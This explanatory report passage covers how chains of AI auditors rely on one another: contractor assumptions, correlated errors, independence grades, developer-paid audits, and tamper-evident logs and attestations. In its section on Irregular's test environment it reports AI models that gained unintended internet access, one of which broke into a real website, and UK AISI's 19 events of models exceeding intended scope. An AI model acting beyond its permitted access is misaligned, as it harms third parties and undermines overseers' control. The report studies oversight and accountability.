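Disclosing assumptions about a contractor's work without testing them is honest and takes little work. It is good enough if the assumptions are minor or another auditor has tested the contractor recently, but not if the result depends on one of them. For example, a model that is assumed to be offline but can look up answers online may score higher than it would in isolation, which could invalidate the measurement. Carve-outs can also accumulate along the chain. The lead may exclude the evaluator's infrastructure, the evaluator may exclude the contractor's, and the contractor may exclude its cloud provider's, so that none of the disclosed assumptions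 is ever tested.

A SOC 2 report can also list assumptions about the customer's own controls. If a lead wants to use such a report as evidence about controls, ISSA 5000 requires it to determine whether those assumptions are relevant to the company it is auditing. The biosecurity evaluator made a similar but unwritten assumption that the developer would not train the model further before release.

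### Who was answerable for Irregular's test environment?

OpenAI (2026) says that Irregular, its contractor for cyber evaluations, notified it on 29 July 2026 of an incident in tests that were supposed to run without internet access. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them. In one test, a model broke into a real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise.

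The two companies' accounts, as far as OpenAI reports them, are compatible:

- Irregular attributes the incident to its environment. Its investigation has found no effects beyond the affected site's own data, and its audit continues. It paused the evaluations and told OpenAI that it had fixed the problems and added safeguards, and the affected third parties were notified. It has also communicated about related incidents with other labs' models in the same environment.
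- OpenAI stresses that the models ran with reduced safeguards that don't reflect ordinary use, and that the incident did not involve a sophisticated escape. It says it will review how it agrees scope with outside testers and sets expectations for isolation, monitoring and stopping a test, as well as how testers notify it of incidents.

Irregular seems primarily answerable because it built and ran the environment and was best placed to test the isolation. But OpenAI had supplied models for tests with lowered safeguards, so it also had reason to make sure the environment was sealed. It could have asked for evidence of a recent isolation test before the evaluation began. OpenAI has promised to review how it sets expectations for isolation, which suggests that the existing arrangements left too much to the contractor.

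OpenAI's account also relies on Irregular's own investigation for its statements about the extent of the damage. Irregular knows its systems best, but it also has the most to lose from a bad finding. Anyone deciding whether to trust the scores from that environment would want somebody else to examine the logs and establish which other results came from tests with the same fault. Since several labs used the environment, a single mistake could affect seemingly independent evidence about several models.

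The answer is different for another incident that OpenAI disclosed at the same time. UK AISI had deliberately given models internet access to make its tests more realistic, and it recorded 19 events in which models went beyond the intended scope. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another lab's model or models. According to OpenAI, UK AISI noticed the activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour. It thinks a possible contributing cause was that it had not explicitly told the agents how they could and couldn't use the connection. UK AISI both designed and operated the test, so there was no supplier to exclude and little doubt about who should answer for the environment.

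### Reusing earlier assessments under SB 813

Relying on earlier audits saves money, and California law provides for it. SB 813, enacted in September 2026, allows the state's Government Operations Agency to designate some AI auditors as independent verification organisations. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency should, where practicable, let people reuse audits and assessments they prepared for "substantially similar requirements", provided the earlier work satisfies the requirements of the relevant section.

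That section is about how auditors qualify for designation, so read literally, the provision doesn't make an old audit of a model count as a new one. Mondaq (2026), a legal commentary, describes a broader practical effect, a significant saving for organisations that have already paid for outside audits under frameworks such as SOC 2 or ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The commentary warns that equivalence isn't automatic and a gap analysis is necessary.

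The statute doesn't mention a gap analysis, but applying the condition seems to require one. A gap analysis means listing every new requirement, finding the earlier evidence that meets it, checking that the evidence covers the right system and period, and doing new work wherever something is missing. Comparing headings isn't enough, because "risk assessment" can mean quite different things in two frameworks.

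In the running example, suppose the developer already has a SOC 2 report on the systems that hold the model's weights. If the report covers limits on staff access, it could partly fill one of the gaps in the lead's risk map, theft by an employee. But if the developer moved the weights to new servers after the report's period ended, the lead would need fresh evidence about those servers. The report also doesn't cover whether checkpoint B helps novices make weapons. The lead should do its own comparison of what the report covers and what the audit needs, because the developer saves money whenever the comparison finds no gap.

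### When the lead can't read the evidence

Sometimes the lead auditor can't complete the steps because a contributor's evidence is confidential. Transcripts of a biosecurity trial may contain information that would help a weapon maker, and a developer may let only one auditor see an unreleased model. thezvi notes, for example, that Transluce won't be able to publish results about OpenAI's internal-only models. An agreement that keeps results from the public could easily keep them from a lead auditor too, though it doesn't have to.

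The lead should first find out whether it needs the restricted material. It may be able to read the transcripts in a secure room without taking copies. It could also send a biologist, trusted by both the developer and the evaluator, to rescore a sample the lead chooses and report only the scores. This adds another person to rely on, but one who works for the lead. Or the lead could run a less sensitive test of its own, if that test would bear on the same claim.

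If none of this works, what the lead may conclude depends on how much of its statement needs the hidden evidence:

- If the result isn't essential, the lead can leave it out of its reasoning and say so.
- If the result matters for one part of the statement, the lead can qualify its conclusion. It might write that the evaluator reported a result within the limit, that the lead did not see the evidence, and that it expresses no view on biological risk. The first part of that sentence only reports what the evaluator found, so the lead shouldn't count it as support for its own conclusion.
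- If the whole statement depends on the result and a qualification wouldn't be enough, ISSA 5000 requires the lead to disclaim a conclusion or, where the law allows, withdraw. The lead could also divide responsibility with the evaluator, as in US financial audits, but only if the evaluator is willing to answer publicly for its own report.

The lead should also disclose who imposed the restriction. A biosecurity laboratory that withholds dangerous details has an obvious reason, and would probably do the same with any lead. A developer that refuses access to its own auditor may also have a good reason, but it is the party being audited. Readers can't take this difference into account if the report only mentions "confidentiality constraints".

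Confidentiality would be a poor excuse for the mistake in the running example. Even if the evaluator had to withhold every transcript from the trial, it could still tell the lead which checkpoint it had tested, because that label would not help anyone make a weapon. The lead should have refused to rely on the result without knowing the checkpoint.

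## How much assurance a second auditor adds

A lead auditor that can't inspect or judge a contributor's evidence can ask a second auditor to test the same claim. Two reports that the model is within limits look much more reliable than one, but how much assurance the second adds depends on whether the second auditor would have noticed a mistake the first one made.

Suppose the lead auditor in the running example had hired a second biosecurity evaluator, and the developer had sent it checkpoint A as well. A second trial with new participants would be good evidence about checkpoint A, because it could expose bad luck or careless scoring in the first. But it would not test checkpoint B, so the second report would repeat the first one's error about checkpoint B while corroborating its findings on checkpoint A.

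### The chance that both auditors miss a fault

Let *p* be the chance that an auditor misses a fault that is really there, and suppose that both auditors have the same *p*. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss it is *p*². If they tend to miss the same faults, their misses have a correlation *ρ* (rho) between 0 and 1, and the chance becomes:

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

The second term is the correlation multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply this to an AI system and the AI auditor checking it, but it works equally well for two auditors of one model. With *p* = 0.10:

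| Correlation | Both miss the fault | Share of the first auditor's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.44 | 5.0% | 50% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

As in the earlier scheming example, one clean report from an auditor that catches 90% of faults lowers a reader's estimate of the chance of a fault from 10% to about 1%. A reader who assumes the auditors are independent would lower it to about 0.1% after a second clean report, but if the auditors' correlation is 0.44, it should fall only to about 0.5%.

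The effective number of auditors is the number of independent auditors whose average would be equally precise. For *n* auditors whose errors have correlation *ρ*, it is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). At a correlation of 0.44, three auditors count as about 1.6 and nine as about two. However many auditors are added, the effective number stays below 1/0.44, or about 2.3.

The effective number doesn't predict how often a group will be right. Both formulas also assume that everyone tests the same claim, so they don't show how confident to be in several claims at once.

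The value of a ninth auditor also depends on why the auditors' misses are correlated. Ghanem and Al-Bander discuss two possibilities, following a criticism by Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations. If some faults defeat every auditor, the chance that all nine miss a fault could be as high as 4.6%. If some faults are just harder to find than others, the same correlation between pairs could give less than 1%. Results from pairs of auditors can't distinguish these cases. The first case includes a developer sending every auditor the wrong checkpoint, which adding auditors wouldn't fix.

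### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Auditors may miss the same faults even when they have nothing obvious in common. Some of the best evidence for this comes from software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested the idea that several people can write the same program separately and use the majority output to hide any one program's mistakes. This works well only if the programs fail on different inputs.

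Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, with instructions not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random test cases. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together in 1,255 tests, including two tests in which eight failed. That is about ten times the roughly 126 joint failures expected if the programs had failed independently.

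Some of the shared mistakes were in geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. Programmers from different universities still made the same mistakes, and the program written by the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with others.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and some of his former students objected that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of these faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers answered that the critics had published no statistical test of independence, and that a NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, had since tested 20 other programs and reached the same conclusion as they had. The two researchers also found that quite different faults could make programs fail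 on the same input.

They concluded only that independence did not hold for this particular problem, and did not claim that multiple versions are useless. But they suspected that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, which seems likely to apply to AI evaluations too. Two biosecurity evaluators who have never met could both choose a planning task that misses the hardest step in making a weapon.

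### Nine AI judges that count as two

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated the correlation of 0.44 from a study of AI judges, which are models that grade answers. The study found that nine judges' votes were equivalent to roughly two independent votes. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that they did not re-examine how the study derived that result.

The original study mostly supports them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers, the correlation was 0.440 and the equivalent was 1.99. With the lower correlation, the chance that two auditors both miss a fault would be 4.5% instead of 5.0%, which hardly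 changes the argument.

On the first task, the judges were wrong 9.1% of the time even when all nine agreed. Independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Using models from different companies helped very little, because the average correlation was 0.39 between families and 0.44 within them.

The models in that study are old, but newer ones don't seem to be more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on RewardBench. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent models. Adding five weaker open-weight models to a panel of six frontier models raised the equivalent number of independent models from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority vote of those eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the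 original three. Adding a second auditor that is independent but much less competent may therefore not be an improvement.

Hossain and colleagues also warn against relying on the average correlation. When errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average can fall while the majority becomes less reliable.

Neither study measured auditors. The judges in both studies answered short questions with known answers, whereas an auditor may spend weeks deciding what to test. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators count as between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, so human auditors' errors may be less correlated than those of models. Without a measurement from real AI audits, 0.44 is an illustration rather than an estimate.

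### Where the correlation comes from

Two auditors of the same model can share quite a lot:

- **Test sets.** Evaluators that use the same benchmark inherit its wrong answers and its gaps.
- **Models.** If both use the same model to read transcripts, both will probably overlook whatever it overlooks. This is worse if it is also the model under audit, or a close relative.
- **Tools.** Irregular ran cyber tests for several labs in one faulty environment, so separate results could have had the same defect.
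- **Data from the developer.** Two auditors that receive the same logs can't see what the logs leave out.
- **Training.** People who learned from the same teachers may have the same idea of what a dangerous result looks like.
- **Funding.** Auditors that depend on the same client have similar reasons to soften the same findings.

A lead auditor could go through this list before hiring anyone and change whatever is most likely to hide a serious fault. For example, the second biosecurity evaluator could have bought an ordinary customer account and tested checkpoint B, regardless of which checkpoint the developer had sent to the first evaluator. Because the safeguards would have been on, the result would support a somewhat different claim, but the lead auditor would have at least some evidence about the model in use.

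### Three grades of independence

Professional codes usually treat an auditor as either independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose three separate grades instead:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Technology shared with the audited system | Who could still alter the evidence undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model, prompts, safeguards, tools and hosting | The system itself |
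| 1 | Another team in the same organisation and reporting line | A different model version, but some of the same tools, safeguards or hosting | The operator or the provider |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party hires and pays | At most the same cloud; different model family, vendor and tools | A provider that fabricates records before committing them |
| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, which has enforceable access | No shared AI components, and a separate route to the data | Someone who compromises the secure hardware |

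The higher evidence grades require tamper-evident records. If a party won't disclose which technology it uses, the second grade can't exceed 1. That grade applies only to AI components, so a person who repeats an important check by hand gets grade 3 for that check.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor that uses the developer's own model to read unverified reports from the audited system therefore gets 0, even if a regulator appointed it.

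In the running example, the developer hired the biosecurity evaluator, so its first grade is 2. The trial used human participants and human scoring, which is grade 3 on technology. But the evaluator relied on the developer's word for which checkpoint it was testing, so the evidence grade, and therefore the overall grade, is probably 1. The lowest grade identifies the weak part of this audit, but raising it wouldn't have prevented the mistake, because even perfect proof that the evaluator tested checkpoint A would not be evidence about checkpoint B.

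### Testing the weakest-grade rule

The argument for the rule is that someone who wants an undeserved good opinion can attack whichever part of the audit is easiest. An auditor under that person's control will sign anything, an auditor that shares the audited system's technology will miss what the system misses, and altered evidence can support any conclusion. Any one of these weaknesses is enough to get the opinion, so high grades on the other parts don't compensate.

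This seems right for a developer that is trying to deceive its auditors, but it is less convincing for one that is merely careless, because accidental faults won't all fall in the weakest part of the audit.

Ghanem and Al-Bander tested the rule on a mathematical model with four kinds of fault and all 64 combinations of grades. They compared each way of combining the grades with the audit's chance of finding and reporting the kind of fault it handles worst:

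| Way of combining the grades | Overstates the audit | Understates the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest grade | 27% of combinations | 23% |
| Average | 92% | 5% |
| Product | 16% | 34% |

Averaging is clearly bad on this measure. Taking the lowest grade is a reasonable compromise, but the three methods ranked audits from worst to best about equally well.

The rule also ranks some audits in the wrong order. In the model, an outside firm with grades of 2, 2 and 2 catches and reports 46% of the faults it handles worst. An internal team with grades of 1, 3 and 3 catches and reports 52%, although its overall grade is lower. Among audits with an overall grade of 1, the share ranges from 0% to 52%. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades and treat the lowest as a summary.

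The researchers chose the values in the model rather than measuring them. For example, they assumed that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it finds and that an outside firm paid by the audited party reports 90%. They warn against quoting the resulting percentages as detection rates for real systems. Some conclusions also depend on the chosen values. The researchers assumed that self-review never reports a fault. If it instead reports 20% of them, averaging the grades ranks audits better than taking the lowest one. The model also leaves out false alarms and anything that human auditors find for themselves.

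For now, a grade of 0 under the rule is a good reason to examine an audit more closely, but a grade of 2 isn't enough to show that the audit was good.

### When the developer chooses and pays

Developers usually decide who audits them. Two auditors who want to be invited back may soften the same findings, even without coordinating.

In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares AI auditing with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted.

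If a developer can shop among auditors for a clean report, the auditors' independence can harm the public, because it raises the chance that at least one of them misses a fault. If a fault exists and two independent auditors each have a 10% chance of missing it, the chance that both miss it is only 1%. But if the developer can try three such auditors and publish any clean report it gets, its chance of getting one is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Additional auditors help only if the developer can't discard their reports.

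The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, found that when plants chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. A second auditor chosen and paid the same way would probably also have reported emissions just below the limit.

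The researchers then changed the terms for 233 of the trial's 473 plants, according to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes. Auditors under the new system were assigned to plants at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool, and independent agencies rechecked a random sample of their reports. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues found that these auditors reported more truthfully and that the plants reduced their pollution.

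The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. It is also easier to recheck a chimney's emissions than a claim that a model isn't scheming. The experiment is still good evidence that the terms of an audit can affect its findings.

More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter urging companies to use evaluators that keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. The signatories also want companies to give several groups the same access as the companies' own safety staff. Anthropic's publication terms for its higher tiers and Transluce's unpaid pilot already partly meet these requests. METR's reviews show that an auditor can criticise a developer that holds a veto, although outsiders can't know what other auditors decided not to write.

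### Alternatives to developer-paid audits

Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Developers would no longer pay evaluators directly, but an evaluator would still have a reason to please a developer if that developer still chose it and controlled its access.

If one pool paid for every evaluation, it could also create a different shared weakness, because a risk that its managers considered unimportant might go untested at every company. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations in 75 reports that developers published about their models. The developers did 68% of them internally. The same few outside evaluators work with multiple developers, some receive money from developers they help evaluate, and much of the funding already comes from the same small set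 of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. These figures cover only what evaluators and funders disclose.

Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for auditors. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, and people to wait before moving between industry and auditing. These measures would help, but the developer would still pay for the audit, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other payment models.

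Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent companies from testing just for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a legal requirement. A law could plausibly stop a developer from dropping an auditor that criticises it, but it would be harder to use the law to make the developer help an auditor discover problems.

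Assigning auditors at random, as in Gujarat, would address selection most directly, but it would be hard to do for every part of an AI audit, because few organisations have the necessary skills and they aren't interchangeable. It might be more practical to let the developer choose the first auditor, while a regulator or a pooled fund chooses and pays a second one to recheck a random sample of claims. The first auditor wouldn't know which claims the second would test, so it would have a reason to be careful with all of them. The second auditor would need a legal right of access, because otherwise the developer could refuse to let it in.

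## How the chain is documented and logged

A second auditor can recheck another auditor's claims only if that auditor kept a record of the work. Financial auditors call this record their working papers and have detailed rules for it. Software engineers have separately developed ways to sign records and expose anyone who alters them later. An audit chain needs both detailed records and protection against tampering, because later auditors can do little with vague notes, however well preserved, and will find it hard to trust even a careful file if its owner could have rewritten it.

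### Working papers

PCAOB's *AS 1215* requires the audit file to let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the engagement understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. That auditor must also be able to tell who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. The current amendments take effect on 15 December 2026. The international standard, ISA 230, sets a very similar test. The UK's audit regulator, the FRC, publishes the British edition, *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 230* (2025). Under both standards, an auditor can use a spoken explanation to clarify the file but not to replace missing documentation.

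Auditors also have to identify exactly what they tested. If they sample invoices, they might record the source, the number of the first invoice, and that they took every 40th one after it. A model evaluator would need to record the checkpoint, the prompts, the settings, the software that ran the test and the scoring method. It should also keep the transcripts, because it can't rerun the test if the developer has since retired the checkpoint, whereas a financial auditor can often get a second copy of a statement from the bank.

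The two standards differ on evidence that contradicts the auditor's conclusion. The PCAOB requires auditors to keep this evidence, along with records of how they resolved differences of opinion. A team member who still disagrees with the conclusion should document the disagreement. The FRC requires auditors to explain how they dealt with the inconsistency, but lets them discard documents that are incorrect or superseded. AI auditors should probably follow the PCAOB's rule. If an evaluator repeats a trial because the first attempt "looked wrong", a reviewer needs both sets of results to judge whether the repeat was justified.

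US auditors must finish their reviews before they release the report, then assemble and close the final file within 14 days of the release. The limit used to be 45 days, according to the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal. Bramwell reports in *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly* that the change leaves less time for improper alterations. British auditors have 60 days. After closing the file, US auditors can add to it but can't delete anything, and they must record who made each addition, when and why. British auditors also can't delete anything until the retention period ends.

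In a group audit, the lead's office must obtain papers from the other auditors before it releases its report, including a summary of significant findings, any contradictory evidence, and enough information to reconcile the figures they audited with those in the group's accounts. Under a similar duty to reconcile the tested model with the released one, the lead in the running example would have had to ask for the checkpoint's identifier.

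Auditors don't always follow the rules. *Audit file assembly* (2024), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, describes the requirements as straightforward but reports that ICAEW still found weaknesses on recent monitoring visits.

### The entries an audit chain needs

Each auditor's working papers cover its own engagement. Mistakes between auditors are easier to trace if everyone also contributes to a shared log, which can be much shorter:

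| Entry | Who signs | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Lead and contributing auditor | Claims to test, and claims the developer would not let them test |
| Hand-over | Developer and auditor | The exact model and configuration, and the date |
| Model change | Developer | Further training, or a new tool or safeguard |
| Scope change | Auditor and whoever asked for it | What they added or dropped, and why |
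| Finding | Contributing auditor | The claim, its declared scope and where the evidence is |
| Developer comment | Developer and auditor | The comment, and any edit or redaction that followed |
| Disagreement | Whoever disagrees | The disputed point and how the lead resolved it |
| Reliance | Lead | The findings it used and how it checked them |
| Withdrawal | The auditor that withdrew | The date, and the reason if the auditor can give one |
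| Final attestation | Lead | The conclusion and the findings behind it |

Two signatures on the hand-over make it harder for either side to claim later that it meant a different version. The withdrawal entry would help in a case like Brumadinho, where one firm hesitated and another signed. The comment entry would cover cases like METR's March 2026 review, where METR reworded an issue after Anthropic had read the draft. Such an edit may be reasonable, but the lead should know about it.

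Anyone who needs to correct an entry should add a new one that refers to the old one. Overwriting the old entry would hide what the other auditors knew when they relied on it.

### Signed digital attestations

A digital attestation ties a statement to a particular file and a particular author. The author makes one in three steps.

**Hashing the model.** A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code called a digest. A common choice is SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit digest. Changing a single character in the file changes the digest completely, and nobody knows how to find two different files with the same SHA-256 digest. Comparing file sizes can miss changes that digests reveal. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that found 298 changed web pages by comparing digests, and 294 of them were the same length as before. Two checkpoints of one model also usually have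 the same size, because further training changes the values of the weights but not how many there are.

A large model consists of many files, so the developer can hash each one, list the digests, and hash the list. The list should also cover the system prompt, tools and safeguards; otherwise the final digest identifies the weights but not the configuration.

**Write a typed statement.** in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, from an open-source project for securing how people build software, defines a simple format. Here it is with the biosecurity evaluator's claim and an invented digest:

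| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | Checkpoint A, SHA-256 digest beginning 7c1e |
| Predicate type | Capability evaluation, version 1 |
| Predicate | The proposition, criteria, method, result, exclusions and expiry |

The predicate type determines how software interprets the predicate. The format doesn't specify what a model evaluation must contain, so AI auditors would have to agree on that themselves, but it does require a subject. According to in-toto's documentation, the project's library for the Go programming language rejects a statement that has no subject or no digest, so an evaluator that wrote only "the model" would get an error message.

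The evaluator signs the record with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An analogy from DevGuard, a software-security tool, is a letter in an envelope whose signatures identify the author and expose tampering, whatever the letter contains. An envelope can hold several signatures, so the organisation and its lead scientist can both sign. Somebody still has to establish that the public key belongs to the evaluator, and anyone who stole the private key could sign in the evaluator's name.

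To use the attestation, a verifier hashes the model being checked. Under an older version of the in-toto specification, the verifier rejects the attestation if no signature matches a known key or if none of its digests matches the file. Attestations that pass go to a program that applies the user's own policy. If the lead auditor ran this check on checkpoint B, the biosecurity attestation would fail immediately.

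The format is stable enough to use. in-toto's *Specifications* lists a stable version 1.0 of the attestation framework, and the project's summary lists 1.1 as the latest version.

The first step is the weak point for AI. The biosecurity evaluator had only chat access, so it couldn't hash the files itself and would have to copy the digest from the developer's hand-over entry. The evaluator's signature would then show which checkpoint it believed it was testing, and the developer's signature would show that the developer had supplied that information.

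### Hash trees and Certificate Transparency

A signature shows who wrote a statement, but it doesn't stop the author from quietly replacing the statement or the recipient from losing it. To prevent this, the parties need an append-only log.

The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which protects websites. Browsers trust a site because a certificate authority has signed a certificate for it. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued themselves false certificates for Google and other sites. Google's engineers then designed Certificate Transparency, in which authorities submit certificates to public logs. Browsers including Chrome and Safari now reject a public site's certificate unless there is evidence that it was logged.

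These logs use a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. Suppose a log holds four attestations from the running example, in the order cyber, security, biosecurity, final. Call their hashes *c*, *s*, *b* and *f*. The log hashes them in pairs, and then hashes the two results together:

```
              R = H(cs, bf)
             /             \
     cs = H(c, s)       bf = H(b, f)
      /      \           /      \
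     c        s         b        f
   cyber  security  biosecurity  final
```

The log's operator signs the root, *R*, along with the number of entries and the time. Changing any attestation would change its hash, then the hash of the pair it belongs to, and then the root.

**Proving that an entry is in the log.** A regulator has the biosecurity attestation and the signed root, and wants to know whether the log contains that attestation. The log only has to supply *f*, the hash of the final attestation, and *cs*, the hash of the first pair. The regulator then:

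1. hashes the biosecurity attestation to get *b*;
2. hashes *b* with *f* to get *bf*;
3. hashes *cs* with *bf*, and checks that the result equals *R*.

The regulator never needs to see the other three attestations. The proof also stays small as the log grows, since a log with a million entries needs only about 20 hashes. (Real logs mark entries and pairs differently before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.)

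**A regulator can check that nobody has rewritten earlier log entries.** Suppose the regulator first looked when the log held only the cyber and security attestations, and kept a copy of the signed root, *cs*. The log now has four entries and the root *R*. The operator supplies *bf*, and the regulator checks that hashing its own copy of *cs* with *bf* gives *R*. If it does, the first two entries are unchanged and in the same order. If the operator had altered the cyber attestation in the meantime, the new root would depend on a different first pair, and the operator would have no practical way to find a value that gives the new root when hashed with the regulator's *cs*.

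The calculation is this short because the old root is one of the pairs in the new tree. For other tree sizes, the proof needs a few more hashes.

### Who has to watch the log

None of this prevents a bad entry, and someone has to check the logs to find one. In 2015 a subsidiary of the security company Symantec issued a certificate for Google's main domain without Google's permission. Google found it because it was checking the logs.

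An audit chain has several natural watchers:

- **Contributing auditors** know what they found, so they are best placed to notice a final attestation that misstates it. They should also look for statements that someone else has signed in their name.
- **The lead auditor** should look for model changes and withdrawals until it signs, and for as long afterwards as its attestation remains valid.
- **An oversight body** can compare the log with what it knows from elsewhere, such as which audits the law required.

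Someone also has to monitor the log's operator, because a dishonest operator could keep two internally consistent versions of the log and show one to the regulator and the other to the auditors. The proofs would work for everyone, so the parties can only catch this by comparing signed roots with each other, or by having outside witnesses sign each root and rejecting any root that lacks their signatures. Letting the developer run the log without witnesses would be a mistake, since the developer knows what each party is likely to ask for.

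### SCITT

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has generalised the idea behind Certificate Transparency from certificates to any signed statement about a product in a supply chain. The result is called SCITT, for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust.

An issuer, such as the biosecurity evaluator, signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. IETF's *SCITT Architecture* (2026) describes how the service confirms that the statement meets a policy and then records it on a ledger, much as a notary would. The issuer gets back a receipt, which contains a proof like the one above and can accompany the statement. In Microsoft's documentation for its own signing service, the verifier hashes the entry, combines the result with the hashes in the proof to recompute the root, and verifies the service's signature on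 that root. The verifier has to recompute the root itself because faulty software might otherwise accept a value that the service supplied without checking it.

A registration policy can restrict who submits statements and in what format. Under such a policy, the service could reject a finding that lacks a digest, an expiry date or a list of exclusions. Like a notary, though, the service doesn't certify that the content is true.

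According to IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, the working group's list of documents, the SCITT architecture became a Proposed Standard only in June 2026. IETF's *SCRAPI* (2026) defines how software should communicate with a transparency service, which the architecture did not, but it was still in the queue for publication in late November.

The same list has 39 related documents, many of them about AI agents. Judging by their titles, the documents include proposals for third-party measurement statements, for evaluation criteria fixed before a run, and for tying released model weights to the hardware that runs them. These would be useful in an audit chain. But anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and one of the 39 is a notice of discontinuation, so the list suggests interest in these ideas more than adoption of them.

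### Committing to confidential evidence

Auditors can log evidence that they can't publish. For example, a biosecurity evaluator can hash its transcripts, record the digest in the log and store the transcripts securely. If a regulator requests the transcripts two years later, it can hash them and compare the result with the logged digest. The regulator can then detect whether the evaluator has swapped in better transcripts, and the public never sees information about how to make a weapon.

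A plain hash is not always enough to keep a secret. Suppose the evaluator commits only to the number of people who completed the task in each of two groups of 200. There are only 40,401 (201 × 201) possible pairs, and a laptop could hash them all in well under a second to find the match. The usual solution is to add a long random number to the data before hashing and reveal that number only with the evidence.

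A hash tree also allows partial disclosure. The evaluator can put its 400 transcripts in a tree, each with its own random number, and log the root. If the lead then picks 60 transcripts to rescore, the evaluator provides only those, each with a proof of at most nine hashes. The evaluator committed to all 400 before it knew which ones the lead would pick, so it can't edit or replace them afterward. It could still have invented transcripts before it logged the root, and a digest is useless if somebody loses the file it was computed from.

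When several organisations are involved, Ojewale and colleagues suggest signed pointers. A party publishes a signed reference to a record in its private log, with a few non-sensitive fields such as a version identifier and a digest. Auditors elsewhere in the chain can then check that the record exists and is consistent with their own, without reading it.

### Audit trails inside the developer

Most of what matters about a model happens inside the company, including the decision to train it further. To document this, Ojewale and colleagues designed an audit trail that records technical events, such as the start of fine-tuning, a saved checkpoint or a new deployment, in the same sequence as human decisions, such as approvals, waivers and attestations. The entry for a waiver, for example, includes its owner, the reason, what it applies to and any conditions. Without a shared sequence, investigators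 often have to piece together the order of events, because many companies keep approvals in email threads and training records in separate software.

Ojewale and colleagues also built a small open-source Python library to show that this is feasible. With a few extra lines, a standard training script logs each checkpoint and evaluation. Another component logs requests to the running model, and a command-line tool collects managers' approvals and reasons. A verifier recomputes the hashes and reports the first entry that doesn't match. They describe the effort and overhead as modest but report no measurements, and they have not tested whether auditors can use the trail or whether it changes anyone's behaviour.

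The library links its entries in a hash chain, where each entry includes the hash of the one before it. This exposes an edit in the middle of the log unless the developer also recomputes every later hash. The chain alone also can't expose the deletion of the most recent entries, because the shortened chain is still valid. To catch either change, someone outside the developer must hold a recent hash. The design allows the log to be anchored to an external timestamping or transparency service for this purpose, and this should be compulsory for an audit chain.

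The format lets each industry or regulator add rules about the order of events, which would suit audit chains well. Ojewale and colleagues give the example of requiring approval before any deployment. A rule for frontier models might require a valid finding for every major risk, each with the digest of the model about to be deployed.

### Audits inside attested hardware

A witnessed log can show that nobody changed a record after it was registered, but not that the record was genuine in the first place. Some processors can help with this by running a program in an isolated area that even the machine's owner can't inspect or alter, and signing a report that contains a hash of the program. The manufacturer vouches for the processor's signing key.

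Ghanem and Al-Bander set out the checks an auditor would make on records from such hardware:

1. Compare the hash in the processor's report with the published hash of the code that was supposed to run.
2. Confirm that the key that signed the records belongs to that code, so that no other program could have produced the signatures.
3. Check each important record's signature and its proof of inclusion in a witnessed log, and check that the log has only grown.
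4. Repeat the important tests with different technology.

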